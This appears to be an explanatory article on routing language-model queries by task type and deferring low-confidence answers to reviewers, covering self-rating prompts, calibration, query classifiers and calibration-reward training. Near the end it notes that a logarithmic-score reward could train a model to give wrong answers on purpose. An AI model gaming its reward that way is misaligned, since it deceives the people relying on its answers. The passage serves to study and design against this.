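# Routing language model queries by task type: accepting factual answers and deferring reasoning-heavy ones to people or stronger models

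## What the policy is and the ideas behind it

Routing by task type is a policy for deciding which of a language model's answers may reach a user without review. The model answers simple factual queries alone, and reasoning-heavy queries go to a human reviewer or a stronger model. For example, a medical AI assistant would answer a nurse who asks for the standard starting dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but would defer a question about which treatment to choose for a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and heart failure.

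The dose query is factual because answering it mainly requires recalling or looking up a stated fact, and the software around the model labels it as factual. The model writes an answer, and the software then asks it to rate its confidence in that answer. It gives a 9 out of 10. The deployer (the hospital or company that runs the assistant) has set a threshold of 7 for factual queries, and the software defers any that are rated lower. Because 9 is above the threshold, the nurse gets the answer immediately. If the rating had been 5, the software would have sent the query to a pharmacist.

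The treatment query is reasoning-heavy. A drug that suits one of the three illnesses may be wrong for another, so the answer takes several dependent steps and some weighing of risks. A strict deployer would have the software send such a query straight to a physician. A more lenient one would let the model draft and rate an answer first, but set the threshold at 10. If the model again rated its answer 9, the physician would get the query along with the draft. The numbers are only illustrative, but the policy is distinctive because it can send two answers with the same rating to different places, since a 9 may be less reliable on the treatment query than on the dose query. A single threshold of 7 would have let both answers through.

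### The proposal

In *Beyond Confidence*, published in May 2026, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues proposed this policy based on a large comparison of language models' self-ratings. They had twelve models attempt 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics and science. After each answer, the model rated itself from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including confidence, effort and ability. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when the task was to retrieve or recognise facts than when it required multi-step reasoning, though other researchers dispute this finding. Effort was usually the most informative rating for reasoning, and confidence or ability for retrieval, but even with the best rating for each kind of task, the ratings remained less reliable for reasoning.

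Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare pairs of queries from medicine and finance. The medical pair is drug dosages and treatment decisions for patients with several illnesses. The financial pair is a company's reported revenue and the risk of a portfolio under given market conditions. The same model may handle both queries in a pair, but its ratings may deserve much more trust on one than on the other. They therefore object to uniform trust thresholds, which they think fail to account for how risk differs between task types.

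A made-up example shows the problem with using one threshold for all tasks. Suppose that among answers rated 9, 96 of 100 factual answers are right, but only 75 of 100 reasoning-heavy ones are. The pooled accuracy is 171 out of 200, or about 86%, which understates the accuracy of the factual answers and overstates that of the reasoning-heavy ones. Raising the threshold to 10 for both types would stop the 25 wrong reasoning-heavy answers, but it would also send the 96 correct factual answers to a reviewer unnecessarily.

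This worry predates language models. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) found that when a classifier's probability estimates contain errors, one threshold for all inputs no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. Later papers, including *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023), call this a local reject option, with one threshold per class or per region of the input space, as opposed to a global one. Routing by task type is a local reject option in which the regions are kinds of task.

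Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose the policy in a few sentences on the broader impacts of their work. They did not build or test it, and they do not specify any thresholds or a method for sorting queries. The closest experiment in their study let models decline to answer hard questions after reflecting on their chances. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together, it was right on 41.5% of the questions it chose to answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved only from 52.4% to 53.2%. The test pooled all the task types, so it does not show whether treating factual and reasoning-heavy queries differently would have worked better.

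The tasks in the study also differ somewhat from the treatment query. Most of the 38 tasks have a definite right answer that a program can check, such as a multiple-choice option. Two competent physicians may disagree about how to treat the patient with three illnesses, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to questions like that.

### The working vocabulary

A *self-report* is a rating the model gives, when asked, of its own answer or its chance of success. The policy requires only that these ratings track errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings come from anything like real self-monitoring.

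*Abstention* means withholding an answer, and either the model or the surrounding software can decide when to do it. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model decided. The prompt instructed the model to judge privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its choice was to be right. It was to give the number of its choice if that estimate was above a stated threshold, and 5, a request for help from a stronger model, if it was below. In one method from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the software decides. The model answers and rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and the software counts every answer rated at or below a cut-off as an abstention.

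*Deferral* means passing a query to a human or another model, with or without a draft answer. Unlike abstention alone, which can leave the nurse without an answer, deferral gives that human or model the job of answering.

*Routing* means choosing which model or person handles a query before any answer exists. In a *cascade*, a cheaper model answers first, and the system defers only if that answer looks unreliable. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two similar designs. A filter in front of the model works with any model and avoids running it on rejected inputs, but it often performs worse because it has no information about where the model goes wrong. A check after the model can use the model's confidence, but is only as good as that confidence. The surveyed systems usually used filters to catch inputs unlike anything in the training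 data.

The policy combines the two designs. Sorting by task type is a filter based on the kind of work a query demands rather than on whether the input is unfamiliar. Comparing the self-report with a threshold is a check after the model. If the software mislabels the treatment query as factual, the self-report is the only remaining check before the draft reaches the nurse, and it has to clear only the lower threshold.

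*Coverage* is the share of queries the model answers without deferral, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those queries. A deployer can nearly always raise selective accuracy by deferring more, so judging any such system requires both numbers.

### Ranking well while overconfident

Whether a threshold works depends on two easily confused properties of the self-reports. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings rank right answers above wrong ones. A model can have one without the other. Suppose, for example, that a model answers ten questions, states its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and gets five right.

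| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 85% | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 75% | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model is overconfident at every level. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, weighted by group size. Here the gaps are 15, about 52 and 75 percentage points, and the ECE is 38 points, which is very poor.

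The ranking is still good. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Pairing each of the five right answers with each of the five wrong ones gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 18 of them, the two tie in six, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in one. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

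A deployer can use this ranking by setting a threshold. At 90%, the software accepts five answers and defers five, so coverage is 50% and selective accuracy is 80%. At 80%, it accepts three more answers, which raises coverage to 80% but lowers selective accuracy to 62.5% (five out of eight).

Replacing 95% with 80%, 85% with 33% and 75% with 0% corrects the overconfidence and brings the calibration error on these ten answers to zero. But the order of the answers doesn't change, so the same five stay on top, and a deployer who keeps coverage at 50% still gets a selective accuracy of 80%. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove that a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change selective accuracy at any level of coverage.

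They also give the best selective accuracy any ranking could reach. If a model gets a share *a* of all queries right, a perfect ranking gives 100% selective accuracy up to a coverage of *a*, and *a* divided by coverage beyond that. For the ten answers, *a* is 50%. At 80% coverage the ceiling is 62.5%, which the model reaches. At 50% coverage the ceiling is 100%, and the model falls 20 points short because a wrong answer rated 95% is among the top five and a right answer is not. Only a different ordering can fix that. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on image classification, a standard rescaling method improved calibration but left most of the shortfall, while averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the answers, reduced it the most.

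Calibration still matters to anyone who takes the ratings at face value. A deployer who reads "95%" that way will expect one error in twenty among the accepted answers and get one in five. The opposite failure is worse for a routing policy, though. A model that gives all ten answers a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

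### From the reject option to model cascades

The option to decline an answer comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for rejecting an input, assuming the underlying probabilities are known. In its usual form, the rule sets a fixed penalty for rejection and abstains when the expected loss from answering is higher. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and asked how much coverage a system must give up for accuracy when it has only a finite sample to learn from. They found that even with simple linear classifiers, guaranteeing zero errors can require rejecting every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied a more practical version in which the user sets a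 tolerable error rate and the method uses labelled examples to decide which inputs a trained network should accept. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, later proved that setting a penalty for rejection, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of rule, which ranks inputs by expected loss and rejects those above a threshold.

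The methods above don't consider what happens after the model rejects an input. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that a person usually has to decide the rejected case and can also make mistakes. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They called their alternative *learning to defer*, and showed that the reject option is the special case in which the person has the same expected loss on every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, reduced the rule to deferring when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise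 in cases where the expert is weak. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects that such a model is useless on the cases it defers, so it can't give the reviewer a worthwhile draft, and the system works badly if reviewers later have less time. The training also tends to need a human decision on every example, which few organisations can supply.

The expert can also be another model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats both people and larger models as experts with different costs, and describes small models that handle most inputs and defer to larger ones when that is worthwhile. It also covers the case where the first model is already trained and only the deferral rule remains to be learned, as it is for most organizations that deploy a commercial language model. The policy of Bhattacharyya and colleagues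 follows this later work in where it sends deferred queries, but its test for deferral is closer to Chow's. The test depends on the type of query and the model's chance of failure, and doesn't account for how well the physician or the stronger model would do on the same patient.

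## Sorting queries into factual and reasoning-heavy

Queries must be sorted into factual and reasoning-heavy before any threshold can apply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't specify how to do this in their proposal, but they faced a similar problem in their study, where they sorted the 38 tasks under five schemes drawn mostly from education and psychology.

| Scheme | What it asks about a task | Labels | Factual side |
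|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's revised taxonomy | Which mental operation does a right answer need? | Remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create | Remember |
| Knowledge type | What kind of knowledge does it draw on? | Factual, conceptual, procedural | Factual |
| Dual-process theory | Is the thinking fast and automatic, or slow and deliberate? | System 1, System 2 | System 1 |
| Reasoning type | Which kind of inference dominates? | Ten labels, including deductive, causal, mathematical and "none/retrieval" | None/retrieval |
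| Answer determinism | Is there one right answer, or does it take judgement? | Objective, subjective | Neither |

The metformin dose query falls on the factual side of the first four schemes, and the treatment query on the other. The fifth scheme can't separate factual from reasoning-heavy queries, because a long calculation has one right answer just as a standard dose does.

The instructions for assigning the labels are more useful to a deployer than the labels. Under Bloom's taxonomy, the labeler considers what a model would still need to do if it already had all the relevant knowledge. Under dual-process theory, the labeler considers how the model would fail. A model that lacks the fact needed for a System 1 task can't recover it by reasoning longer, while a model that knows every fact needed for a System 2 task can still make a mistake partway through the derivation. Neither test depends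 on the subject. For example, a request for the formula for the area of a circle is a mathematics question, but it requires only recall.

Three models that were not part of the main experiment (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the labels. Each judge got the scheme, a description of the task and one example question, and the majority label was used. All three chose different labels in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled by hand. The judges disagreed a lot for strong models working from long, carefully edited definitions. Their average agreement was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If there were only two, equally common labels, two judges would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean that they agreed about 79% of the time. The three judges would then split two to one on roughly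 a third of the tasks.

The schemes also separate factual from reasoning-heavy tasks differently. Failures were easier to predict on factual, System 1 and retrieval tasks, as the policy assumes. But they were also easier to predict on tasks at Bloom's "evaluate" level, the second highest of six, which covers judging whether a claim or solution is sound. Only one task landed in "remember", the level closest to a factual query, so the researchers dropped it when they compared which ratings predict failure best. For a deployer who wants labels that match the study's evidence, the dual-process or reasoning-type definitions are therefore a better choice than Bloom's levels.

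### From whole tasks to single queries

These labels all apply to whole tasks, so every question in a benchmark got the same label, whatever it required. A science exam may ask for the symbol of an element in one question and the yield of a reaction in the next, but under a task label both count as recall or both as reasoning. A deployed system gets one query at a time, with no description of the task it came from, and has to label each one.

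The finding that self-reports work better on factual tasks doesn't necessarily apply to queries that a router has labelled factual. The router will mislabel some reasoning-heavy queries as factual, so the accepted answers will include some for which self-reports are less reliable. The size of this effect depends on the router's error rate, which the task-level study did not measure.

Labelling single queries is possible. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of systems that choose between language models, used DeepSeek-V3.1 to assign a Bloom level to each query and checked the labels in a small study with people. But it used the levels only to describe the skills a query requires, and measured difficulty separately by counting how many of 42 models got the query right.

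Query type should be kept separate from difficulty, because factual queries can be very hard. One task used by Bhattacharyya and colleagues asks for obscure facts, such as the year in which a philosopher introduced a certain phrase. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 22% of those right when it had to answer, against 56% on a hard causal reasoning task. Most commercial routers sort by difficulty or "complexity" to save money by sending easy work to cheap models. The policy sorts by type to decide how far to trust a model's self-report. A question about an obscure fact therefore belongs on the factual side even if the model will probably get it wrong, and the policy relies on the self-report to flag the error.

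### Four ways to label a query

Fixed rules are the cheapest way to sort queries, costing almost nothing, and they are easy to audit. Developers can often predict the kind of query from where the user types it. A "look up a dose" box on a hospital screen will mostly produce factual queries, while a free-text box for case discussions mostly won't. Merge's *Routing policies*, the documentation for one company's routing software, describes rules that the software checks in order of priority until one matches. Such rules fail when people type the wrong kind of question into a box.

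Other rules score the text itself. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects applications to many models, offers a scorer that uses seven signals, including reasoning language, code, technical terms and prompt length. Lo's *AutoRouter* reports that adjusting the signals to the expected traffic raised accuracy from 90.8% to 95.2% on a mix of 240 prompts, about the same as sending every prompt to Claude Opus. Such rules add very little delay. Merge reports that its complexity scoring takes 1 to 4 milliseconds, and LiteLLM describes a rule-based signal that takes well under 1 millisecond.

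Surface features may have little to do with what a query requires. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared its rule-based router with a shuffled control, which cost the same but ignored what each query was about. The rule-based router did not do significantly better than the control, but a second router, which sorts requests by meaning, did. At the same saving of about 58%, the second router got 82 of 90 checkable answers right, compared with 71 for the rule-based one. The rule-based router's poor result is fairly credible because a company has little reason to publish bad results about its own product.

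A trained classifier is the next step up. The newest kind, which vendors call a decision model, reads a request along with a set of questions and returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Cloudflare's *Changelog* gives median delays of 209 milliseconds for its decision model Clef, 39 for the smaller Clef-flash, and 524 for Jev, a competitor from Typesafe. LiteLLM measured Jev at 127 milliseconds, so it makes sense to time these systems on one's own network.

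Trained classifiers tend to fail on requests unlike those they were trained on. Cloudflare reports that Clef scored 97 out of 100 and Clef-flash 67 on a standard test of sorting requests by intent, which includes some requests that fit no category. On a set of requests about home appliances, Clef-flash, the smaller model, scored 98 and Clef scored 83. A vendor's average score is therefore a poor predictor of how well a classifier will handle a hospital's queries.

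Rewording a query can also change where a router sends it. Lu and colleagues paraphrased queries, swapped in synonyms and added typos, then checked whether each router still picked the same model. Consistency was low for the commercial routers they could test and for several academic ones. They attribute the academic routers' inconsistency partly to BERT, the older language model those routers use to read the text. A routing policy could therefore treat "metformin start dose?" and "how much metformin should she begin on?" differently.

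The third method is to ask a general language model for the label. It needs no training data, and the deployer can write the definitions in plain English, including the tests above. But it adds a model call to every query it classifies. In LiteLLM's comparison, Anthropic's small model Haiku took a median of 688 milliseconds, and Jev did the same job for 96% less. Haiku matched the expected label on 74% of calls, and Jev matched it on 95%. The people who wrote the test prompts also wrote the expected labels, with no independent review, so the accuracy figures deserve less weight than the timings.

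Classifiers can misjudge follow-up messages in a conversation. If a user asks for a plan to redesign a component and then types "Yes, go ahead", the second message looks trivial but authorises a lot of work. LiteLLM's language-model classifier originally saw only the latest message, so it could label such a follow-up as simple. The company has since added settings that let the classifier read earlier turns, but its rule-based scorer cannot use them.

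The last option is to use the model's own effort rating as the label. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' effort ratings are significantly higher for System 2 tasks than for System 1 tasks, and that the ratings aren't just a proxy for prompt or response length. The rating adds only a few words of output if the system already asks for a self-report. If the model gives it after answering, though, the label comes too late to save the compute used for the answer or to send the query straight to a physician.

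A deployer can't tell from the difference between two groups' average effort ratings how many individual queries would fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. Larger models also report less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the deployer would have to reset the cut-off with every change of model. More seriously, the label and the later confidence check would no longer be independent. A model that overlooks the difficult part of a query may report both low effort and high confidence, and both safeguards would then fail together. It is better to use high reported effort to move a query from factual to reasoning-heavy than to use low reported effort to clear it.

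Of the four, fixed rules followed by a trained classifier look like the best starting point for most deployers. The rules handle cases where the application already has the answer, and the classifier handles free text. Relying on rules alone can cause more prompts to fail. In a benchmark by TrueFoundry, another routing vendor, text-scoring rules saved 78% to 95% of model costs, compared with 30% to 75% for Jev, but more of the medium and hard prompts succeeded with Jev. Part of the rules' extra saving probably came from sending hard prompts to models that couldn't handle them.

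### Routers already on the market

Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (September 30, 2026) introduced a router that uses a classifier to judge each request's complexity, then picks a model by weighing expected output quality against cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

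That trade-off may suit a company summarising support tickets. For a hospital, it would mean about ten more failures in every hundred requests, and the money saved on model calls would probably be small compared with the cost of those failures. The four scores are more interesting than the benchmark result because they include stakes and context, which a deployer needs to consider when deciding what to release without review. None of the five academic schemes includes either, since they don't describe the kind of thinking a query needs.

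OpenAI built a router into GPT-5 in 2025 to choose among the company's own models. When Lu and colleagues tested it, GPT-5 was the most accurate system on easy, medium and hard queries. Hard queries also cost much more than easy ones, which suggests that the router could distinguish them to some extent, although reasoning models tend to write more on hard problems anyway. GPT-5 cost far more than most rivals, and it could not send easy queries to cheaper models from other companies.

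In December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on its free and cheapest plans. They got the fast model by default and had to choose the reasoning model themselves. Leaving users to sort their own queries is a poor substitute for automatic switching in a setting like the hospital, because a nurse who thinks a query is a simple lookup has no reason to choose the slower model.

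Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI at work, complained in June 2026 that routers underrate work that isn't mathematical. This is plausible for routers that score a query's text on signals such as length, code and reasoning language. "Should she stay on metformin?" has five words, no code and no reasoning language, yet answering it may require weighing kidney function, blood sugar and the patient's other drugs. Such a router would score a short algebra exercise as harder.

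The remedy is to base the labels on the system's actual work. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its router on how models perform on real developer work rather than on benchmark scores. Its experience is with programming, so a hospital or law firm would have to collect and label its own examples, including many short, plainly worded questions that turned out to be difficult.

### Queries that mix recall and reasoning

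Suppose the nurse asks for the starting dose of metformin for a patient with kidney failure. The wording is almost the same as in the original dose query, so a classifier could easily label it factual. But doctors generally avoid metformin in severe kidney failure because the drug can build up in the body. A model that only retrieves the standard dose will give an answer that is dangerous for this patient, even though it is correct for most. The model has to identify the kidney condition as relevant, find out how severe it is, and apply the right restriction.

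Bhattacharyya and colleagues told their judges to classify a task that contains both elements by the one that decides success or failure. The task is System 1 if the model would fail mainly because it lacked a fact, and System 2 if it would fail mainly through faulty reasoning despite having the facts. A capable model has probably seen both the standard dose and the kidney warning many times, so it is more likely to fail at putting them together, which makes the nurse's query reasoning-heavy. If the nurse asked what the official label says about metformin and kidney function, the query would be factual, since the model can look up the passage that answers it.

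In their instructions for Bloom's taxonomy, they told the judges to assign the lowest level that fully accounts for what a task requires. This rule is sensible in research because it keeps a difficult subject from inflating the label, but a deployer should not copy it either. In a router, it would push doubtful queries to the factual side, where the checks are weaker.

The query may not mention the kidneys. The nurse may have the patient's record open and type only "starting dose of metformin?", or may have mentioned the kidney failure twenty messages earlier. TrueFoundry's classifiers read only the last user message and the last system message, so they would miss the earlier remark unless the application had copied it into the system message. InfoQ reports that practitioners raised a similar worry about Cloudflare's router, asking how its stakes score would hold up over a long session. A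 safer design takes the relevant facts from the patient's record and keeps any warning active for the rest of the conversation once it has been triggered.

### Which mistake costs more

Labelling a reasoning-heavy query as factual is the more serious mistake, because the answer then has to meet only the lower threshold and an error can reach the patient. If the software labels a factual query as reasoning-heavy, a pharmacist spends a few minutes confirming an answer that was probably right.

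In the made-up accuracy figures from earlier, 96% of factual answers rated 9 were right, compared with 75% of reasoning-heavy ones. Suppose a review costs $10 and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs $200. Releasing one of these factual answers then has an expected cost of $8, which is less than a review, so the model should answer alone. Releasing a reasoning-heavy one has an expected cost of $50, so a person should review it. Sending the factual query to review by mistake wastes $2, while releasing the reasoning-heavy answer by mistake wastes $40, or 20 times as much.

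The software should send a query to a reviewer whenever the expected cost of releasing the answer exceeds the $10 cost of a review. If *p* is the probability that a query is reasoning-heavy, that expected cost is 8 + 42*p* dollars, which passes $10 once *p* is above about 5%. Even a query that is 90% likely to be factual should therefore go to a reviewer. Decision models are convenient here because they return probabilities, but the deployer has to check that about one in twenty of the queries given a 5% probability of being reasoning-heavy actually are. Merge's scorer similarly sends borderline requests to more capable models, but it treats any score below 0.4 as clearly simple. Its score measures complexity rather than probability, so the two cut-offs aren't directly comparable, but a deployer shouldn't assume that a default designed to save money is cautious enough for this purpose.

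When factual queries are common, erring toward review can overload the reviewers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 queries are factual, all the answers are rated 9, and the classifier mislabels 10% of each type. The 10 reasoning-heavy queries accepted by mistake cost $400, while the 90 factual ones sent to review cost only $180. But those 90 also double the reviewers' workload, from 90 queries to 180. If the reviewers can't keep up, they may start approving drafts without reading them properly, and the assumption that they catch every error will no longer hold.

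Splitting a mixed query can relieve some of that pressure, provided the factual parts are useful on their own and nobody could mistake them for the full answer. For the kidney query, the model could retrieve the standard dose and the label's warning about kidney function, leaving the pharmacist to decide whether the drug suits this patient. But a nurse who sees the standard dose before the pharmacist answers may act on it, so the software should show the retrieved facts only to the pharmacist, as part of the draft.

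A query can also be unsafe to release when every part of it is a lookup. If an answer depends on three facts, and the model gets each one right 96% of the time, independently of the others, all three will be right only about 88% of the time. In the example above, releasing the answer would then have an expected cost of about $23, well over the price of a review.

The same arithmetic shows when the stakes of a query should override its type. If a wrong dose of a drug can kill, the potential harm is so great that even 96% accuracy doesn't justify releasing the answer, whatever the query's label. The simplest way to handle such cases is a fixed list that the software checks before it runs the classifier. A hospital might list certain drugs, along with any dosing question about a child, a pregnant patient or someone with kidney failure. Low stakes can also override the type. If a nurse asks for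 help rearranging a staff rota and a mistake would cost $20 to put right, an answer that is 75% likely to be right has an expected cost of $5, so the model might as well answer alone even though the query is reasoning-heavy.

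## Asking the model to rate itself

Once a query has a label and an answer, the software compares the model's rating of itself with the threshold. The deployer chooses what to ask the model, whether to ask before or after it answers, and whether to train it to rate itself well. Most hospitals use a commercial model that they can't retrain, so they control only the first two choices.

A prompt that the software sends right after the answer might read:

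> You have just answered the question above. Do not change your answer. Now give three ratings from 1 to 10, as numbers only, in this order. Effort: how hard did you have to work on this question? Ability: how capable are you of answering questions like this one? Confidence: how sure are you that your answer is correct?

For the metformin dose query, the reply might be "2, 9, 9". High effort is a warning sign, unlike high ability or confidence, so the software has to reverse the effort scale before it applies a threshold. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put confidence last to keep it from influencing the other ratings.

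### What to ask

The seven ratings come mostly from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate a situation. Three concern competence (effort, ability and understanding), and three concern feelings (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to one's goals). The seventh is confidence, which nearly all earlier work used alone. The prompts didn't define any of these terms, so the results reflect how each model interprets words like "effort".

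Confidence was rarely the best predictor of failure. The table shows the average AUROC gain, in percentage points, from using a model's best single rating instead of confidence.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary (3) | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open (9) | 8.4 | 8.9 |

A gain of 10 points would raise AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80, for example, a large improvement for changing one word in a prompt. But these gains are calculated using whichever rating turned out best for each model, so they can't be negative and may be partly luck. A deployer who has to pick a rating in advance should expect a smaller gain.

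Effort was usually the best rating for reasoning tasks, and confidence or ability for retrieval tasks. Effort didn't come second on retrieval tasks either, which makes sense because recalling a wrong dose takes a model no more work than recalling the right one. The software already has a label for each query, so it can use confidence or ability for the dose query and effort for the treatment query. If the label is doubtful, effort is the best default in these results. The win counts don't show how much worse a deployer would do with the second-best rating.

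The ratings about feelings added almost nothing on their own. Averaging all seven ratings gave an AUROC 7 to 12 points lower than confidence alone, because the weak ratings diluted the strong ones. Combining them with gradient boosting, which learns from labelled examples how much to weight each rating, beat confidence alone by 5 points for proprietary models on standard tasks and by 17 points for open models on hard tasks. Combining ratings is therefore worthwhile only if the deployer has answers already marked right or wrong.

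More elaborate confidence prompts add little to this. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked four of the models to reason aloud, rate each step separately, or list four guesses with a confidence for each. For GPT 5.2 mini, the last two methods reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89, but a plain ability rating also reached 0.89. For the two open models, effort ratings beat all three methods. Effort ratings were also the least overoptimistic, while confidence ratings on hard tasks stayed much too high even in large models.

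### When to ask

Suppose a model answers a dosing question correctly in six attempts out of ten. A rating given before the model answers measures whether it can solve the question. The model has only the question to go on, so the best possible rating is 60% on every attempt. A rating given afterward measures whether that particular answer is right. The model can then also assess its reasoning and its answer, so it could in principle rate the six right answers high and the four wrong ones low.

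A rating of the first kind can still do very well on calibration error and AUROC. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions whose difficulty was spread evenly from trivial to impossible, and rated each answer by the question's true chance of success, ignoring the answer itself. This rating had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. It could rank questions well, but it would have given a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same rating.

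Real models fall well short of that. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence, and compared several training methods on mathematics problems. Two of the methods trained the model to predict the share of its attempts at a question that succeed, one before reasoning and the other after answering. Ratings given before reasoning had AUROCs of 0.68 for the smaller model and 0.51 for the larger one, compared with 0.79 for both when given after the answer. The larger model's early ratings still had an ECE of only 0.023, close to the best in the study, apparently because it gave nearly every question the same number.

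CALIBER has the model rate itself at both points. It trains the early rating on the share of attempts that succeed and the late rating on whether this attempt succeeded. For the smaller model, ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best single-rating method, and AUROC was slightly better. For the larger model, CALIBER's ECE was the lowest by a small margin, but two other methods had a slightly higher AUROC. To check whether the targets matter, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. The larger model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics and from 0.111 to 0.256 on trivia questions. With the targets swapped, the smaller model did about as well on mathematics but worse on the three unfamiliar datasets.

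The late rating changes with the answer, but only slightly. On unfamiliar datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points after a right answer and fell by 3.6 after a wrong one, which is half a point or less on a ten-point scale.

Those models had special training. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) asked for ratings from commercial models that had no such training. The early prompt told the model not to solve the problem, only to think briefly about its complexity, the number of steps and what might go wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the ratings.

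| Model | Questions | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Asking the model to rate itself after answering, rather than before, helped in five of the six rows, but most of the gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Claude's gain on mathematics was larger than that variation, and its ratings before answering were no better than chance. A model's self-ratings may not predict whether it will get a long calculation right until it has tried. GPT-5.4's ratings were worst on factual questions, the opposite of what the routing policy assumes.

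Kale reports that asking for a rating after the model answers costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as asking before, mainly because the model has to write the answer first. This hardly matters for factual queries, which the model will answer anyway, so the software should ask afterwards. An early rating is more useful for reasoning-heavy queries. A lenient deployer who lets the model draft treatment plans could skip the draft when the early rating is very low and send the query straight to a physician. An early rating alone does not justify releasing an answer.

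### Training the model to rate itself

The usual way to train a reasoning model is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that accurate confidence pays. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer, and subtracts a penalty known as the Brier score:

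reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

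Some penalties for bad confidence lack this second property. If the reward used the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would expect a reward of about −0.31 for giving it with 30% confidence. It could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, so training could teach it to give wrong answers on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this because it is bounded.

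They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the necessary passages to give the model reason to be unsure. Compared with ordinary training, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six datasets not used in training, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The gain in AUROC matters more for routing than the better calibration.

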